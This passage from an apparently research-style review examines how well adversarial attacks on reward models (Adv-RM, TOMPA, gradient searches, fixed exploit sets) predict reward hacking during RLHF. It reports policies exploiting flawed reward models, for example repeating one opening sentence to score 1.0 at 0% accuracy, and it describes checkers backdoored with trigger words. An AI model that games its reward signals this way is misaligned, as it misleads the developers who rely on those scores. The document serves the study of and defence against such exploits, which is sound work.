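AutoAttack's record supports using a standard set of attacks as a first test. It missed part of the weakness in two defences, but it estimated robustness better than the original papers did for 48 of 49 models, without being tailored to any of them. A standard suite for reward models could combine Adv-RM, TOMPA, an editing search and a set of transferred exploits, all with published settings. Testers could run it on every new model and save tailored attacks for models that do well. A developer who knew the suite in advance could still build a defence to fit it, so a good result would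 only show that the model was worth testing further.

### The case for fixed exploit sets

Fixed sets remain useful because they take little compute to run. Running all of RewardHackBench takes 2,406 scores, less than a fiftieth of the number Tamber and colleagues' search may use on a single response. A developer can run a fixed set on every saved version of a reward model during training, which would be impractical with a full search.

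Fixed sets are also repeatable. Two runs of an adaptive search on the same model can give different success rates because the search involves chance. If a search succeeds on 70% of prompts for one version and 74% for the next, developers can't tell from that alone whether the model got worse. With a fixed set of 1,000 exploits, they might see failures rise from 20 to 90, and they can list which items changed. Fixed sets are best at catching this kind of regression, where an update brings back an old mistake.

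Critics of non-adaptive testing still see a use for it. Tramèr and colleagues ask researchers to include such tests as a sanity check and to put them in an appendix. Carlini and colleagues report that existing, unmodified attacks broke many defences. A reward model that fails on a stored set of exploits needs repair whatever a new search might find, so it makes sense to run that test first, since it takes less work.

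The exploit set has to grow to stay useful. After each adaptive search, testers can add the confirmed exploits and record which model each one came from. If they keep some of the new exploits out of the training data, they can see whether a repair works on exploits that weren't used to make it. They need the record of sources when comparing models, because a set built through repeated attacks on one model will make that model look worse than the others.

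## Whether adaptive attacks predict reward hacking in training

Developers test a reward model because they plan to train a policy against it. An adaptive attack can prove that exploits exist, but that doesn't mean a policy will learn them.

A policy in RLHF is an adaptive attacker, because training pushes it towards whatever its reward model scores highly. But it starts out producing sensible text, gets no extra reward for low quality, and usually has a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting model. A dedicated attack such as Adv-RM or TOMPA may therefore find exploits that training never reaches. It may also miss some that training does reach, because every attack searches only some kinds of response.

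### Which exploits a policy can reach

The KL penalty makes some exploits too expensive. Suppose a policy switches from the starting model's ordinary answers to always writing one particular response y. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would write y. The switch improves the training objective only if

gain in reward > β · log( 1 / π₀(y) )

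If the starting model gives each token in a 2,048-token string a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty with β at 0.01 is about 141 points. TOMPA's strings outscored GPT-5's answers by 16 to 26 points on the Llama-based reward model, which would not offset that penalty, though the comparison is rough because reward scales differ between studies. Always opening with a phrase that the starting model uses once in 1,000 answers adds a penalty of only 0.07 points. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off for their attack, so its success doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would produce the same gibberish.

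A policy also has to write an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was "python", the policy trained with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with an unaltered checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

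The loss of accuracy depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy used it before training. An attack success rate doesn't measure either quantity. For example, if one trigger adds 0.8 to the expected reward but appears in 1 response in 10,000, and another adds 0.1 but appears in 1 in 5, the products are 0.00008 and 0.02. The second trigger is therefore more dangerous, even though it adds less reward.

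The length of training also matters. In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

### A policy trained for too long

Bukharin and colleagues directly compare Adv-RM's attacker with their over-trained policy. In the synthetic experiments, 8.3% of the policy's responses to training prompts were exploits by the standard definition and 2.9% by the strict one, while the attacker's success rate was above 90% by both definitions.

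The strict figure of 2.9%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, is hard to distinguish from what the starting model would produce by chance, without any training. If scores on the gold judgement are normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, and some of those will also score above average on the reward model under test.

Over-training may still have done harm. If it lowered the quality of every response by half a standard deviation, only about 7% would fall below the strict threshold. Reward hacking can be a small loss of quality spread over many responses, and a success rate that counts only severe failures will mostly miss it. The dedicated attack greatly overstates how often a policy writes very bad responses, but the comparison doesn't measure how much average quality a policy loses.

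### Policies trained on hardened reward models

If attacks find the weaknesses that matter in training, repairing those weaknesses should improve training. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by training policies on reward models that they had retrained on Adv-RM's exploits. In the synthetic setting, these policies showed little reward hacking. Their best gold score was only slightly higher than that of ordinary RLHF, and most of the benefit came later in training, when the ordinary policies got worse.

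With real preference data, policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, as measured by two LLM judges and another reward model on 128 held-out prompts. On RewardBench, however, the hardened reward model was ahead by only a fraction of a point.

Repeated rounds of hardening also give some evidence that attack results predict training outcomes. Policies did best after two rounds, when Adv-RM stopped working. However, RRM, a simpler defence that requires no attack, was also a strong baseline. It adds responses from unrelated prompts to the training data, though Adv-RM's training was more stable.

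Tamber and colleagues ran a similar test with reward models that had received their combined adversarial training. Policies trained on these models drifted less from the starting model than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, and drifted least at the higher training strength. Less drift could mean that a policy learned less, so the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table shows how policies trained on the hardened reward models did against those trained on the ordinary one.

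| Strength of adversarial training | β | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but modest. For comparison, RLHF with the ordinary reward model scored +0.29 and +0.21 against a model without RLHF.

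The high-strength reward model had a worse loss on ordinary validation pairs than the model without adversarial training, but it produced better policies. A developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected it. The results don't show how closely attack success tracks these gains, because the preference scores are for reward models with 8 billion parameters and the attack success rates are for the 3-billion versions. On the smaller version, nearly all masked-language-model attacks still succeeded after combined training. If the larger one is similar, a reward model can remain easy to attack and still produce better policies.

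Hardening against one kind of exploit may also help with others. Beigi and colleagues found that an attacker trained to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, although it wasn't directly rewarded for sycophancy. Their Auditor, a detector trained alongside the attacker, also helped suppress exploits outside the domain it had trained on.

### Two process reward models that failed differently

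Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against two process reward models that they had already attacked with gradients. Each policy started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the policies failed in quite different ways under the two reward models.

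When the policy was trained with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. It learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition rephrased without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
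|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest can't reflect much progress towards correct answers, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy was so small that it could rarely solve these problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward through correct answers. A stronger policy might also have improved at mathematics.

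With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A solution's score was the lowest score among its steps, so a solution with steps scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 would get 0.4, while a single harmless sentence scoring 0.99 would get 0.99. Adding a step could lower the score but not raise it, so the best strategy was to stop before doing any mathematics.

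The gradient search had missed this exploit because it could only add tokens to solutions that were already complete. A failed attack is evidence only about the responses the attack could have produced. For Skywork-1.5B, the gradient search's success correctly predicted that a policy could exploit the model, although the policy wrote full solutions instead of the attack's strings of connecting words.

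Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers train a policy on a process reward model and track the policy's true accuracy before deploying the reward model.

### When a successful attack gives a false alarm

The opposite mistake also occurs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that check mathematical answers against a known correct one. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the language model checked only those the program rejected.

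One verifier was a small DeepSeek model without special training. Adding it to the rules raised the policy's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when training used the rules alone, and the researchers saw no reward hacking. They then fine-tuned the same model to judge answers better. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision also improved. But the policy learned to fool the fine-tuned verifier, and the best version of the policy reached only 55.6%.

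Huang and colleagues also tested a range of verifiers with adversarial patterns, such as blank characters and garbled text. These patterns easily fooled every verifier that writes out its reasoning, with or without fine-tuning. Both DeepSeek versions therefore failed this test, although the policy exploited only one of them. A verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning resisted the patterns much better, and a policy trained on it showed no reward hacking.

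Chance also limits how well any test can predict the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Li and colleagues trained ten policies on the same judge, changing only the random seed. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Even someone with a perfect list of that judge's weaknesses could have estimated only the odds of a collapse.

The same experiments show that a repair can prevent collapse in training without stopping a new attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on tokens that it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, and in one comparison of ten seeds it cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42. But a new search found tokens that the repaired judges still wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. These results come from one policy and judge pair, so it's unclear how often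 a partial repair is enough.

### Studies that compare several reward models

To learn whether a test predicts training outcomes, researchers need to run it on many reward models, train a policy on each and compare the results. Most such studies measure accuracy on ordinary response pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with policy performance and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies.

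*RewardBench 2* lists the benchmark scores of eight strong reward models, in a group it calls on-policy, beside the scores of policies trained with them using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 55.5, produced the best policy, and the correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published figures, is −0.22. But the policies' scores all lay between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was little difference to predict.

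Accuracy does seem to separate very good judges from poor ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that check responses against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. Training with GPT-OSS-120B led to less exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

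*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations for a different measure. The paper studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing the better response. Such a model can choose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it contains a bulleted list. The paper's fidelity score counts a choice only if it is correct and the stated reason matches a reference explanation.

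RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but on one of those benchmarks RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained one policy with each model's rewards, the reward rose steadily for both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

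Across all the reward models tested, policy performance correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy and at 0.92 to 0.96 with the fidelity score, depending on the benchmark. The paper doesn't give the number of reward models, but the figures are consistent with a set of seven, made up of two Qwen models, the four versions that the researchers trained from them, and RRM-32B.

Much of the contrast between accuracy and the fidelity score comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the paper's results are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score, so the fidelity score still does better, but by much less. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only seven models. A correlation of 0.37 from seven independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.88.

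The fidelity score isn't an attack, and it doesn't apply to scalar reward models because they give no reasons. The studies that compare attacks or adversarial patterns with training outcomes cover even fewer models.

| Study | Models with both results | Test before training | Agreement with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | 2 process reward models | Gradient search | Right for Skywork, wrong for Qwen |
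| Huang and colleagues | At least 3 verifiers | Fixed adversarial patterns | A false alarm for one DeepSeek version |
| Bukharin and colleagues | One reward model and its hardened versions | Adv-RM | Less successful attacks went with better policies |

None of these studies calculates a correlation between attack success rates and policy quality, and with so few models a correlation would mean little. A convincing study would need dozens of reward models, several training runs on each, and more than one kind of attack. It would also have to keep the starting policy, the prompts and β the same, since each affects which exploits the policy can reach.

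### What an attack costs compared with a trial run

Two rounds of Adv-RM take three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF. The table breaks down the A100 GPU hours, calculated from the running times Bukharin and colleagues give for 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Stage | Ordinary RLHF | With two rounds of Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Train the original reward model | 32 | 32 |
| Train two attackers | – | 384 |
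| Retrain the reward model twice | – | 64 |
| Train the policy | 192 | 192 |
| Total A100-hours | 224 | 672 |

Training one attacker takes 192 hours of computing, the same as training one policy. A developer who has enough compute for one attack could instead do a trial run with the actual policy, prompts and KL penalty. The trial run would measure reward hacking directly, so the developer wouldn't have to guess which exploits the policy would find.

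Detecting a drop in response quality during a trial training run requires human evaluation or another trusted judgement. Bukharin and colleagues point out that such evaluation is expensive and can miss small declines. A trial run also produces few clear exploits for retraining the reward model, while Adv-RM produces many and labels them without human help.

Developers can also use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, update the reward model and train the policy again. Using a simulated gold judgement, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that reward hacking decreased with each iteration, although the gains began to level off after three. This approach focuses on exploits the policy has reached, but it can find them only after training has begun to reward them. Bukharin and colleagues did not include it among their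 baselines, so their results don't show whether a dedicated attacker is more useful than another round of ordinary data collection.
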